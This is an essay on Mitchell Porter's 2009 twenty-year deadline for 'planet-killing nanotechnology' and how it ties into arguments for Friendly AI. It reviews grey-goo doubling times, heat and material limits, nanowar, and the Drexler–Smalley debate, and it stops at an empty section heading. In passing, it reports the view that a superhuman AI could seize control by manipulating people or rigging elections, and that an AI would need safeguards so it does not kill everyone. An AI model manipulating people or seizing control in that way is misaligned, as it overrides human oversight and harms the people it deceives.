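# Timelines to planet-threatening nanotechnology and their role in arguments for near-term superintelligence

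## The twenty-year claim and its terms

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed manufacturing method in which very small machines would carry molecules to chosen positions and bond them there. Nobody has built such machines, but since the 1990s some writers on artificial intelligence have expected them within years or decades and have feared that they would allow someone to destroy civilisation. Some of these writers treat the expected date as a deadline for building a safe superintelligence (an intelligence that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field).

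In *How to get that Friendly Singularity*, Mitchell Porter, a contributor to the discussion site LessWrong, found it hard to see how twenty more years could pass without people becoming able to make "planet-killing nanotechnology", and so gave it "twenty years maximum before we're in the endgame" (Porter, 2009). GreaterWrong (2009), a mirror of LessWrong, dates the post to 10 October 2009, so the twenty years end in October 2029. As of October 2026, seventeen of them have passed.

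### What the post was for

Porter mentioned the deadline only as an aside. He was trying to set out the "master plan" behind Eliezer Yudkowsky's work on what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was the AI theorist whose writings had drawn most of LessWrong's readers together. Porter did not claim that Yudkowsky would endorse his account, which he described as "what my Inner Eliezer thinks", followed by the changes Porter himself would make. The "Singularity" in the title is the arrival of superhuman intelligence.

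The plan starts from the prediction that strongly superhuman intelligence will arrive in the "historically immediate future" unless a technological disaster ends civilisation first. Porter took the rest of the century as an absolute upper bound on that future. He specified a technological disaster because a natural one of that size is extremely unlikely on so short a timescale, and he thought nothing smaller would stop progress towards superhuman intelligence. The sentence about nanotechnology comes next and opens with the word "Personally", so the twenty years look like Porter's own estimate rather than part of the reconstruction. However, Yudkowsky had put his own dates on a nanotechnological war some years before, as *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* recounts.

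From there Porter argued about values. Where intelligences want incompatible things, the higher intelligence will win, so human values have their best chance if the "seed" from which the superintelligence grows is already friendly to humans. Friendliness will not come by itself. Porter's example was an expected-utility maximiser, a machine that takes whichever action *a* gives the largest value of

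Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U is a number for how much the machine values that outcome. All the machine's cleverness goes into estimating P and searching through the actions. U is a separate component, and a designer can put anything there that the machine is able to parse. Porter compared it to a calculator, which will try to evaluate any expression one types in.

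The remaining steps are to find whatever plays the role of the utility function U in human decision-making, to idealise it, and to build a superintelligence that acts on the result and continues to do so as it improves itself. The "truly fast" route would leave even the first step to an AI. Its interim goal would be to infer the human utility function, with safeguards to prevent it from killing everyone during its research, and it would then turn itself into the ideal agent.

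Porter's amendments concern other matters. He believed that current physics leaves out consciousness, and that the sciences the plan relies on would have to be rebuilt to include it. He also wanted human neuroscientists and decision theorists to start working out at once what sort of decision-making system a human being is, without waiting for an AI to do it.

The plan does not depend on the twenty-year claim, which affects only how much time there is to carry it out. Without the sentence on nanotechnology, the outer limit would be the end of the century.

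### The exchange with readers

The post drew 69 comments, most of them about consciousness or about whether one superintelligence should rule the world. One reader called the nanotechnology sentence an extraordinary claim, noted that nobody else seemed to have commented on it, and asked whether it was the common educated view. This reader expected self-replicating nanotechnology to take at least a few decades, and perhaps over a century, unless an AI singularity came first.

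A second reader objected that self-replicating nanotechnology had long existed, in the form of bacteria, and had not yet killed the planet. Somebody replied, "They came close", presumably referring to the oxygen that early photosynthetic bacteria released into the atmosphere. Another comment was that all life, including humans, meets that definition.

Porter answered that he had meant diamondoid mechanosynthesis, the mechanical assembly of diamond-like solids, and that he did not think making free-living replicators that way would need twenty more years. Asked what the experts thought, he conceded that diamondoid mechanosynthesis and its products existed only in simulation. He put "experts" in quotation marks and said the only ones were people who had spent years designing and modelling it: Eric Drexler, the engineer who first popularised the idea, Ralph Merkle, and Robert Freitas, who now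 heads a company called Nanofactory Corporation. He acknowledged that an outsider would first have to ask whether their expertise was about anything real. He thought the criticism had become less prominent and that a few more chemists from outside the group were taking an interest, but he still called the topic controversial.

Porter had no current expert forecast. He cited a 1994 remark by Drexler, which another reader traced to a paraphrase by someone else, probably Vetter (1994), in *10/21/94 Foresight Gathering*. He also cited an interview in which Freitas agreed that the design of an "ecophage", a replicator that eats the living environment, should be rather obvious to anyone with the relevant skills. Porter said that he was not an expert but had studied the literature, and that at least one type of replicator looked "dangerously easy to make", though it would take a decade or two of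 research and development.

That is thin support for a maximum. A maximum is a much stronger claim than a best guess because it leaves almost no room for the work to take longer, yet Porter attached no probability to it and based it on his own reading of designs that nobody had tested by building them. The exchange did make the claim easier to check, because it narrowed "planet-killing nanotechnology", which could mean many things, to a free-living replicator made by diamondoid mechanosynthesis. The claim will be wrong if people don't know how to make one by October 2029.

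The narrower claim about self-replication differs from the claim about a threat to the planet. Bacteria copy themselves in the wild without killing the planet, and a new replicator might do the same. A technology might also do terrible damage through weapons that don't copy themselves.

### Nanotechnology, old and new

Much of the confusion in this subject comes from the word "nanotechnology", which already meant "very different things to different people" when Garfinkel (1990) wrote about it in the *Whole Earth Review*. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, about the width of four zinc atoms side by side. The director of Cornell University's National Nanofabrication Facility used the word for making ever smaller devices with the techniques of the chip industry, while Drexler used it for something far more ambitious.

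The US National Nanotechnology Initiative officially defines nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres, where unusual phenomena make new applications possible. This includes existing technologies such as carbon nanotubes, scanning tunnelling microscopes and DNA origami (strands of DNA that fold themselves into designed shapes). Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a short review for a grant-making organisation, points out that none of these can manufacture large objects to a program. It puts the American government's 2015 nanotechnology budget at more than 1.5 billion dollars but finds no focused effort to develop that kind of manufacturing. Total nanotechnology spending and the range of nanotechnology products on sale therefore provide very little evidence about Porter's deadline.

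The ambitious kind has two overlapping names. "Molecular nanotechnology" goes back to Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986), which described small mobile "assemblers" that would bond atoms into almost any stable pattern. "Atomically precise manufacturing", or APM, is the newer name and refers to something closer to a factory. Drexler described to Open Philanthropy a "nanofactory", a machine of desktop size or larger that would take in simple molecules made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Inside, arrays of tiny devices with motors and gearboxes would grip the molecules, move them into place and build up an object from a data file, much as a 3D printer does with plastic. He said the concept does not include a universal assembler that could make any possible object, and he regards the case for APM as stronger than the case for the assemblers of 1986.

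The chemical step is called mechanosynthesis. A device would hold a reactive molecule, bring it to a selected site on the workpiece and make the bond there, then repeat the operation at the next site. In ordinary solution chemistry, the chemist controls the conditions, but the molecules react wherever they happen to meet. When the product is a stiff, diamond-like solid, the process is called *diamondoid* mechanosynthesis. The performance Drexler projected in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) is based on calculations about machines that do not exist. His figures include positioning to about a tenth of a nanometre, which is less than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms, more than a million operations per second in each device, and a one-kilogram product in under 10,000 seconds, or a little less than three hours.

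### Replicators

A replicator is a machine or organism that makes copies of itself from materials around it. The replicators that made nanotechnology frightening come from *Engines of Creation*. University of Toronto Magazine describes them as nanometre-sized machines that run on sunlight, blow about on the wind and feed on naturally occurring chemicals, until they have consumed every living thing and left a "grey goo" behind. Porter's free-living replicators are of this kind, as are the "diamondoid bacteria" of more recent AI debates, a phrase that Yudkowsky seems to have coined, according to *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

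The people who planned molecular manufacturing had by then moved away from such machines. In *Nanobots Not Needed*, a statement from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, Treder (2005) denied that runaway nanobots had any part in modern plans. He wrote that some eventual products might be nanobots, such as medical ones, but that no credible researcher expected these to metabolise or reproduce. Drexler, in a comment on a journal article, called the grey goo scenarios popular fantasies that had grown out of rather different statements in his first book, and added that even those statements concerned ideas that were obsolete within a few years. Both men had reason to distance themselves from the image, but their engineering point does not depend on their word. A nanofactory could make another nanofactory from feedstock that someone supplies, and it would not need to forage, survive the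 weather or outgrow algae to do so.

Porter's deadline therefore applies to a machine that the field's own leaders were not trying to build. Progress towards a nanofactory is not the same as progress towards his replicator, though his claim could still be true, since he wrote of people being *able* to make one.

His reply also answers the objection about bacteria only in part. *Grey goo is unlikely*, another LessWrong essay, avoids the objection by using "nanobots" only for self-replicating microscopic machines whose mechanisms differ from those of all biological life in ways that make them superior. But whether such machines would be superior is the point in dispute. Many living things already replicate and compete for the same sunlight and chemicals, so anyone who predicts that a new replicator will overrun the rest should explain what it does better.

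### Seed AI and Friendly AI

A seed AI is an AI that starts below human level and is designed to improve itself. People hope or fear that each improvement will make it better at improving itself. A LessWrong summary of "The Singularity", the philosopher David Chalmers' analysis of the idea, describes how this loop could lead to a rapid explosion of intelligence. Porter used "seed" a little more loosely, to include a human mind modifying itself or some mixture of human and machine, though he noted the general view that AI has the advantage.

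"Friendly" is a technical term here. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used it for an AI whose design makes it benevolent. Such an AI need not be pleasant to talk to, and he insisted that human psychology is a poor guide to how an AI would behave. The nearest word today is "aligned".

### Three questions in one sentence

Porter's sentence conflates three questions: when the technology will arrive, whether it would be catastrophic, and what its arrival would mean for AI.

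Any date for developing APM assumes that it is feasible. Open Philanthropy found little consensus on whether it is, or on when, "if ever", anyone might develop it. Someone who thinks APM is infeasible has reason to reject Porter's early date and any later one.

Even if the date were right, the danger would need its own argument, and some of the people most convinced of the technology disagree with Porter about where the danger lies. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, both told Open Philanthropy that runaway replicators are physically possible. But both expected other dangers from APM, chiefly cheap new weapons in large numbers, to be likelier and to matter sooner. On their view, a nanofactory could bring on a crisis before any free-living replicators existed, so Porter's deadline would be tied to the wrong machine.

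The connection with AI is the loosest of the three. Porter went from nanotechnology to an "endgame" for superintelligence within a single sentence, without explaining how one leads to the other. *For FAI*, a LessWrong post on how to present the case for Friendly AI, treats programmable replicators as less probable than AI at or above the human level and as unnecessary to the argument, since a machine smarter than people could take control by manipulating them or rigging elections. Porter used nanotechnology to date the endgame for AI, but the reader who expected nanotechnology to take several decades, or a century, made that estimate conditional on superhuman AI not arriving first.

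## What nanotechnology would need to do to threaten a planet

A timeline for "planet-killing nanotechnology" should specify which event it predicts, because the phrase could refer to at least four: an accident with replicators, a war between states that have molecular manufacturing, the spread of large numbers of cheap weapons, or a nuclear war that starts because a government anticipates the technology. These events would need different machines, so they would probably happen at different times. Two people could agree on the year nanotechnology becomes dangerous but have quite different technologies in mind.

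### From one atom to a factory

The simplest relevant ability is moving single atoms by hand. Laboratories have done this for decades, using the fine tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to move an atom to a chosen spot, but the method is far too slow for building machines. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) estimated that a basic self-sufficient replicator would need at least 70 million atoms. Placing them at one atom a minute, without breaks or mistakes, would take more than 130 years.

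Reliable mechanosynthesis would require a machine that makes chemical bonds unattended, millions of times over, and nearly always in the right place. Freitas thought his replicator could copy itself in about 100 seconds at the speeds Drexler projected. But if each operation added one atom and one in a million went wrong, the copy would contain about seventy misplaced atoms and might not work.

A factory that can make its own parts is a much bigger step. It has to produce every kind of component it contains, including the motors, bearings and control computers, and assemble them. People would still supply the raw materials, power and cooling. But once a factory can build another, output can grow exponentially, and the cost of the machinery stops being much of an obstacle.

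A replicator that lives outside the laboratory must work without those people. Phoenix listed five abilities that true grey goo would need: mobility, a shell, control, metabolism and fabrication. Anissimov (2004) repeats the list in *More Dangers from Molecular Nanotechnology*. Simple bacteria have all five. A factory on a desk needs fabrication and control, but its owner could provide the rest. Metabolism looks especially demanding, because a replicator must be able to digest everything in the biosphere to consume all of it. The fastest-growing bacteria copy themselves in 15 to 20 minutes, but Freitas pointed out that they can do this only on certain foods and at the right temperature and acidity.

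Mass-producing weapons requires only the factory and weapons worth making, so Drexler and Phoenix expected it to matter sooner than runaway replicators.

### Four dangers

Accidental grey goo has the most prerequisites. Somebody would have to develop reliable mechanosynthesis, self-copying machinery and all five of Phoenix's abilities, and then lose control of the result. A factory that cannot move or feed itself does not gain those abilities by malfunctioning. Freitas took the danger seriously enough to write a paper on it, but he thought replicators able to eat the biosphere were "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident" and would take long, deliberate work.

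The second danger is nanowar, Yudkowsky's 1999 term for large-scale military use of molecular nanotechnology, which he ranked above grey goo. It needs the self-copying factory but no free-living replicator. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud 1997) describes how such a war could start between roughly equal powers. A state whose factories copy themselves could repeatedly double its arsenal at very little cost, and most countries have enough natural resources for an arsenal many times larger than any in history. Each country would know that its rivals could do the same and that a late starter would fall several doublings behind, so every side would feel pressure to begin first. Once the arsenals were large and in close contact at sea and in space, shooting first would also be an advantage. Many of the weapons would be new, secret and untested, so it would be hard for any side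 to be confident that it could survive an attack and retaliate.

Gubrud worried about how much ordinary destructive power two sides could build and how fast they could use it. He was dismissive of more exotic weapons. He thought a self-replicating germ that kills people with particular DNA was possible, but that it would endanger its makers, probably be easy to defend against, and be useless against an enemy whose war machine ran without people.

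Cheap mass production of otherwise conventional weapons requires even less, because a factory that is cheap and fast enough need not copy itself. In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, Umbrello and Baum (2018) considered what would happen if states, terrorist groups and others could cheaply build large stockpiles of weapons compact enough to hide. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, adds that the technology could speed up the design and testing of new weapons.

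Umbrello and Baum doubted that this would end in disaster. Only ten of some 200 nations have ever built nuclear weapons, and only two of those ran an open-ended arms race. Most states now prefer precise weapons with low explosive yields, and if these became cheap, Russia and the United States might find it easier to give up nuclear ones. Better sensors could also expose hidden arsenals. They saw the main danger in rogue groups, but tentatively expected the military effects to be good on balance, partly because few such groups want to destroy the world. But nuclear weapons are a weaker precedent than they look, because they are expensive and need scarce materials, which is one reason so few countries have them. A cheap general-purpose factory would remove that restraint for many other weapons. Even so, these weapons would threaten the whole planet only if they led to a general war or included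 something much worse than guns and missiles.

The prospect of nanotechnology could lead to nuclear war before any of the machines exist, if a government believed a rival was about to get them. Gubrud expected nuclear weapons to remain a powerful deterrent until nanotechnology was highly refined, but he also expected new forms of attack to make them vulnerable eventually. A government that foresaw the loss of its deterrent would have a reason to use it, or threaten to, while it still worked. The crisis could come early, since Gubrud thought a race would probably begin once molecular manufacturing seemed to be about five years' effort away. It could even come over a technology that turned out to be impossible. However, he thought democratic leaders would probably recoil from starting an unprovoked war, even a non-nuclear one, against a large rival that had lost its nuclear weapons. The scenario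 also requires governments to take molecular manufacturing far more seriously than they have so far.

### A hundred doublings

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, count a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson among the earliest warnings about grey goo, before the term existed. But the idea owes much of its reputation to a calculation in Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which Freitas and Merkle quote. Drexler imagined one replicator in a bottle of chemicals, copying itself every 1,000 seconds. If only the original made copies, there would be 36 new ones after ten hours. Because each copy also makes copies, there would be more than 68 billion (2³⁶). In less than a day, they would weigh a ton.

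Extending this to the whole planet takes one more line. A population that starts with mass *M*₀ and doubles every τ seconds has, after *t* seconds, a mass of

*M*(*t*) = *M*₀ × 2^(*t*/τ).

Suppose the first replicator weighs 10⁻¹⁵ kg, about as much as a bacterium. Freitas used 1990s estimates that the biosphere contains 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg of carbon in about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg of living matter. Carbon is the main ingredient of a diamond-like machine, so 10¹⁵ kg is a reasonable estimate of the replicators' maximum total mass. Reaching it means growing by a factor of 10³⁰, which takes roughly 100 doublings (log₂(10³⁰) ≈ 99.7). At 1,000 seconds each, that is 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

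The total time hardly depends on the size of the biosphere. If the estimate of that size is wrong by a factor of ten, the total changes by a little over three doublings, or less than an hour. The copying time matters much more. With a smaller starting machine and a copying time of 100 seconds, Freitas got 7,600 seconds, just over two hours. His formula assumes that each new part goes to work as soon as it is finished. If each copy has to be complete before it starts copying, the same machine and copying time give about three hours. He also calculated 76 seconds for machines that copy themselves in one second, but thought that speed was probably unachievable.

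The replicators have little visible effect for most of this time. After 50 doublings, or 14 hours, the 1,000-second replicators weigh about a kilogram altogether. After 90 doublings, or 25 hours, they have consumed about a thousandth of the biosphere. Nearly all the destruction happens in the last three hours, so the calculation depends on whether the final doublings can go as fast as the first. They could in Drexler's bottle, for as long as the chemicals lasted, but on a planet the replicators run into several limits.

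### Distance, materials and energy

Replicators would have to spread to reach new food. Freitas assumed that small ones would drift at about the average wind speed, 10 metres per second, and calculated that they would take about a month to spread around the Earth from a single release. Those in the middle of an infested area would have nothing left to eat, so only those near its edge could keep copying themselves, and their numbers would grow much more slowly than exponentially.

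However, this limit applies mainly to accidents, which start in one place. Freitas calculated that 10,000 evenly spaced release points would cut the minimum spreading time to six hours, and a million would cut it to 40 minutes. He concluded that distance alone does not rule out a conversion in 1,000 seconds or less. The essay *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* relies on the same point, that the speed of an advancing front does not matter if the replicators spread through the living world before they start destroying it.

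Raw materials would also limit a replicator. Carbon makes up about 23 per cent of the human body, which Freitas took as representative of living things, but only about 0.03 per cent of the Earth's crust. A diamond-like replicator would therefore have to get its carbon mainly from living things rather than rock. Even living matter contains elements in the wrong proportions. When Freitas compared it with published designs for diamond-like machine parts, sulphur was the scarcest element. The designs contained 19 to 41 times as much sulphur as the best natural source. A machine that had to collect 41 times as much raw material could take up to 41 times as long to copy itself, and the 28 hours would become 47 days. A different design might need less sulphur, which would reduce the delay.

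The limit on energy is harder to avoid. Burning a kilogram of wood releases about 19 million joules (19 MJ). Drexler estimated that making a kilogram of carbon-rich product by straightforward methods would dissipate about 100 MJ, so replicators would have to burn at least five kilograms of wood for every kilogram they built. Freitas therefore doubted that they could turn all the carbon in the biosphere into copies of themselves using chemical energy alone. The carbon they burned for fuel would still be lost to living things, at least for a time. Sunlight would add energy only slowly, because on a clear day it delivers at most about 10 MJ to each square metre, a tenth of the chemical energy stored in the plants that typically grow there.

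### Waste heat

At 100 MJ per kilogram, building 10¹⁵ kg of replicators releases 10²³ joules of heat, about what Freitas calculated for burning the entire biosphere. In the 28-hour scenario, the replicators release half of this heat in the last 1,000 seconds, at nearly 300 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The heat would boil or burn the material they feed on long before they could consume it all.

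Freitas turned this into a speed limit. A warm body radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so the waste heat *P* that the Earth can get rid of at a surface temperature *T* is

*P* = 4π*R*²εσ*T*⁴ − *P*(sun),

where *R* is the Earth's radius, ε is a number for how well the surface radiates (he used 0.97), σ is a physical constant, and *P*(sun) is the absorbed sunlight. In this simple model, which leaves out the greenhouse effect, sunlight alone keeps the surface at about 281 kelvin. If the replicators may warm it by 4 °C, the formula allows them about 10¹⁶ watts, around a thousand times what humanity generated in 2000. Releasing 10²³ joules at that rate takes 10⁷ seconds, or about four months.

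Freitas's own figure is longer, at about 20 months to consume the biosphere with 4 °C of warming. Later discussions of grey goo often repeat this number, but it does not quite fit the rest of his paper. His table gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or 19 months, for the last round of copying alone. He also says each earlier round in the heat-limited period takes half as long as the next, which doubles the total to a little over three years. However, the table seems to assume far too much heat. Its entries are consistent only if the last round dissipates 5 × 10²³ joules, five times the energy he elsewhere says the whole biosphere contains, and the machines could not release more energy than they could obtain. Four months is therefore probably closer to correct under his assumptions. All of these estimates are months or years, while the doubling calculation gave hours.

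This result depends on how much energy the machines waste. Drexler thought that dissipation might in theory fall to 0.1 MJ per kilogram if nearly every chemical step were reversible. In Freitas's table, that cuts the last round, at 4 °C of warming, to 14 hours. Freitas knew of no design that efficient, and he expected early machines to be not much more efficient than natural enzymes. Plants and other photosynthetic organisms take in about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix. The heat limit therefore strongly constrains crude replicators, but it constrains very efficient ones less, and those would presumably come later.

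This limit also takes effect late. A machine that dissipates 100 MJ per kilogram and copies itself in 1,000 seconds gives off 100 kilowatts per kilogram, so the population would not reach 10¹⁶ watts until it weighed about 10¹¹ kg (100 million tonnes), which takes 24 hours. The limit therefore doesn't change the first day of the 28-hour calculation, but it stretches the last four hours into months. Anissimov cites a lower ceiling from Robert Bradbury of about 10¹⁵ watts for all the nanomachines that the Earth could run continuously. With ten billion people, that would allow about ten kilograms of nanomachines each. This would still be ample for a war, because killing people takes far less machinery than converting forests.

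Replicators that worked slowly would avoid the heat but give the biosphere time to grow back. Freitas estimated that they would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of all living matter each year to outpace regrowth. He wanted satellites to watch the Earth's surface for unexplained hot spots, and he called for an immediate moratorium on building artificial replicators that forage for themselves. In a mailing list reply, *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), Hal Finney raised several concerns about the paper but thanked Freitas for bringing numbers to a debate that had mostly lacked them.

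Early warning helps only if someone can act on it, and four months would be a short time to invent defences if nobody had built them beforehand. Freitas and Merkle report that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy, and that Bill Joy, a prominent critic of nanotechnology, objected to any such shield.

### Building one on purpose

Drexler gave an economic argument for dismissing grey goo. In 2004 he and Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which he summarised for general readers in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004). He wrote that systems that do not replicate themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to do molecular manufacturing, so nobody has an incentive to take on the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would require. He thought the chief danger was how people would choose to use the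 technology amid economic and strategic competition.

This argument is convincing when applied to manufacturers, because a company that wants to sell goods has no use for a machine that can digest plants. It also rules out most accidents, since people cannot lose control of a replicator that nobody has built. But it assumes that builders want to sell something, and some people have other motives. People write computer viruses, for example, which make nothing anyone would buy. Drexler wished he had called grey goo "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", which describes a weapon better than an accident.

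*Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* makes this reply, arguing that safeguards against accidental replicators are important but do not remove the threat. It says the world would need a kind of immune system, able to detect even stealthy replication at very low concentrations, before such replicators became possible. Some of the limits on an accident would also give less protection against an attack, because an attacker can choose many release points and would not have to convert the biosphere. Freitas himself considered attacks meant to destroy living things, without feeding on them, to be the more difficult case. His conversion times are therefore not a minimum for how long a catastrophe would take.

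The likelihood of such an attack depends on whether anyone both wants a weapon that would probably kill its makers and can build one. States have little motive to build one, for much the same reasons Gubrud gave against the genocidal germ. A small group of fanatics might want one, but Freitas expected the design to take long and exacting work, so they would probably have to steal it or wait for very good tools. Unless biologists arrive at something similar by another route, such as mirror life (organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the natural ones), the factory would almost certainly come first. Whoever could build a free-living replicator would already be able to mass-produce weapons, and quite possibly their enemies would too. The estimated date for deliberate grey goo should therefore be later than the one for nanowar, and anyone who expects both should use the nanowar date as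 the deadline.

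## Reasons given for a short deadline and the objections to them

Porter's post gave no reasons for his twenty-year timeline, but people who expected molecular nanotechnology soon had several. They pointed to living cells, computer models of the chemistry, a series of laboratory firsts, the speed at which a self-copying factory could multiply, and the rewards for whoever developed the technology first. Most of these are better arguments that the technology is possible than that it is near.

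### Living cells as proof

Every living cell contains molecular machines. In *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture* (2008), the physicist Richard Jones describes one of them, the ribosome. It reads a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order the RNA encodes, and that order determines the protein's shape and function. Jones criticizes Drexler's designs but accepts the ribosome as proof that complex assembly is possible at this scale. Supporters of the designs also expect engineers to do better than evolution did, because engineers can plan ahead and choose stiffer materials.

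The best-known objection came from Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes (cage-shaped molecules of carbon). In a 2001 *Scientific American* article, he argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Drexler answered in an open letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) includes it and three further letters between the two.

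Drexler wrote that his assemblers had no such fingers and did not need them. They would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, and he compared them in this respect to enzymes and ribosomes. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, so they cannot build anything that is unstable in water, and that biology has never made a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. He added that if Drexler had a dry chemistry as precise as that of enzymes, chemists had missed it for centuries. Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together and prevent most side reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Smalley compared this to making a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He thought only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably this way.

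In *If biology is so smart*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, Jones pointed out that Smalley's argument would also rule out ordinary chemistry. Smalley had said that reacting atoms could move in so many ways that no robot arm could guide them to the right product. But nobody guides the molecules in a flask either. They follow the route that takes the least energy, which usually leads to the product the chemist wants. Holding one molecule in place on a surface leaves fewer ways for the reaction to go wrong. Jones also cited an experiment in which researchers used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to push two iodobenzene molecules together and join them into biphenyl. They did this at 20 kelvin, and also had to add and remove electrons with the tip.

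Smalley therefore did not show that mechanosynthesis is impossible. His remark about the short list of reactions is harder to dismiss. A factory that makes its own parts would need many reactions, and one reaction at 20 kelvin does not show how many others would work.

Jones had a different objection, which I find more convincing than Smalley's, although Jones did not claim to have proved anything impossible.

 

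Jones argued that biological machines work because they are soft. At room temperature, heat keeps molecules jostling. Proteins depend on this jostling to fold, and biological motors depend on it to run. Gears made of diamond would have to run in spite of it. In *Natural complexity, engineering simplicity*, also on Soft Machines, Jones went through a list of replies from Freitas and Merkle. He agreed with them that diamond-like motors do not need this thermal noise, but said it would probably harm the motors.

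Freitas and Merkle also wrote that the gears would sit inside sealed housings, safe from stray molecules. But a manufacturing machine has to take in raw materials and let out products. A computer chip works outside the clean factory where it was made because only electrical signals go in and out. A nanofactory would need a valve that admits one kind of molecule and keeps out water and oxygen almost perfectly. Supporters cite the pumps in cell membranes, which sort molecules. Jones replied that those pumps work by flexing and let some of the wrong molecules through.

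Chris Phoenix replied to this whole line of argument by saying that evolution misses good designs. Graphite is very strong, and chemists have made graphite sheets of more than 200 carbon atoms in solution, yet no organism makes it. Jones answered that nanometre-sized machines were the first thing life had to evolve and have been evolving the longest, so they are probably close to the best possible designs at that scale. He added that small organisms need toughness and self-repair more than strength.

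The cell is thus good evidence for soft machines that work in water, but much weaker evidence for the stiff, dry ones Porter had in mind. It also gives no indication of when people might build either kind. For thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane, people could see from birds that heavy things can fly.

### Designing the chemistry in advance

Drexler compared his theoretical work to studies of spaceflight before Sputnik and to calculations of nuclear chain reactions before the Manhattan Project. If the physics is already known, engineers can design the machines before they have the tools to build them, and construction can start as soon as the tools arrive.

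Freitas and Merkle took this furthest for diamond. Their 2008 paper, *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis*, proposes nine molecular tools for a scanning probe in a very high vacuum. The three main tools remove a hydrogen atom from the surface, add a hydrogen atom, and place a pair of carbon atoms. The other six are auxiliary, and include handles and a tool for transferring hydrogen. The paper presents a complete set of theoretical reaction pathways for these tools.

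Such calculations take a lot of computing. The Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200 atom surface* reports that an earlier team that included both men used more than 100,000 processor-hours, or over eleven years on a single processor, to model a tool placing two carbon atoms on a 200-atom diamond surface. The simulated placement succeeded at room temperature and at 80 kelvin.

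A computer model of a reaction starts with every atom already in position. To perform the reaction, somebody has to make a tip with exactly the modeled structure, check that it has the right atoms at its end, bring it to the right site, find out whether the bond formed, and then get the tool ready for the next operation. The Nanofactory Collaboration, Freitas and Merkle's own project, lists procedures for recharging used tools among the work still to do. It also lists the risk that molecules escaping from surfaces, seals and tool handles will contaminate the workspace, and the need for reaction sequences that keep the half-built workpiece from rearranging itself.

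The first problem in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, another of Jones's Soft Machines posts, is that surfaces often rearrange into structures that simple models do not predict. Small machine parts are mostly surface, and the designers of molecular gears had assumed that a structure would be stable if every atom had its normal number of bonds and no bond was badly strained. Jones cited quantum calculations in which the surfaces of diamond particles 1.2 and 1.4 nanometres across rearranged spontaneously. Freitas and Merkle replied that most tiny diamond crystals keep their structure if other atoms, such as hydrogen, cap the loose bonds at the surface. Jones answered that this depends on size and shape, so each part needs its own calculation or experiment.

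Jones also wrote that the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* were much too low wherever they could be compared with detailed simulations. Freitas and Merkle pointed to experiments in which crystal surfaces that do not line up slide over each other with very little friction. Jones accepted the experiments but doubted that they applied, because they used rigid surfaces, whereas very small parts would be floppy.

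The US National Academy of Sciences reviewed Drexler's calculations in 2006. Open Philanthropy notes that the academy's report identified no specific technical flaws in them. However, the report concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions the systems they describe would eventually carry out, or their speed, error rates and efficiency. Design work of this kind may well save time later, but it cannot supply the first working tool. A deadline that relies on it needs a separate estimate of how long building that tool will take.

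### A run of laboratory firsts

Experiments did seem to be moving quickly. Researchers at IBM built the first scanning tunnelling microscope in 1981. In 1989 Don Eigler, also at IBM, used one to spell the company's name in xenon atoms on a nickel surface, and the biphenyl experiment followed little more than a decade later. In about twenty years, people had gone from seeing single atoms to moving them and then to bonding molecules, all with the same kind of instrument. Someone extrapolating from this progress in 2009 might expect simple machines in the next decade and factories in the decade after that.

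Each of these experiments showed only that specialists could do something once, usually in extreme cold. A factory depends on how many operations a machine can do per second and how many go wrong, and a list of firsts shows no trend in either. MIT Technology Review's *Nano Hype* described the same gap in molecular computing, where researchers had demonstrated a single molecular switch but nobody had shown how to wire billions of them together. *When will artificial molecular machines start working for us?* (2011) reported that synthetic molecular switches had become commonplace while designed molecular machines were still rare. In 2009 the record consisted of isolated demonstrations, though laboratories have since gone further.

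Supporters proposed two routes from these demonstrations to a factory. Freitas wanted to improve scanning probes until they could build diamond directly. Drexler preferred to begin with soft materials, and described to Open Philanthropy a kind of 3D printer made of biological molecules that would work in liquid. Motors would move its head in steps of about a nanometre, and the head would uncap chosen sites on a surface so that building blocks drifting past could attach there. This machine would be too floppy to place small molecules accurately, so its users would have to build stiffer machines with it, and eventually dry factories.

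Jones thought the soft route was the more promising way to make nanomachines, but he did not see how anyone would get from soft machines to diamond ones, because the two need incompatible environments and design approaches. Still, he told Open Philanthropy that he could not rule the transition out. A comment under his *Six challenges* post called a fifteen-year timeline "simply not credible", whether or not the technology ultimately proved feasible.

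### The first factory that copies itself

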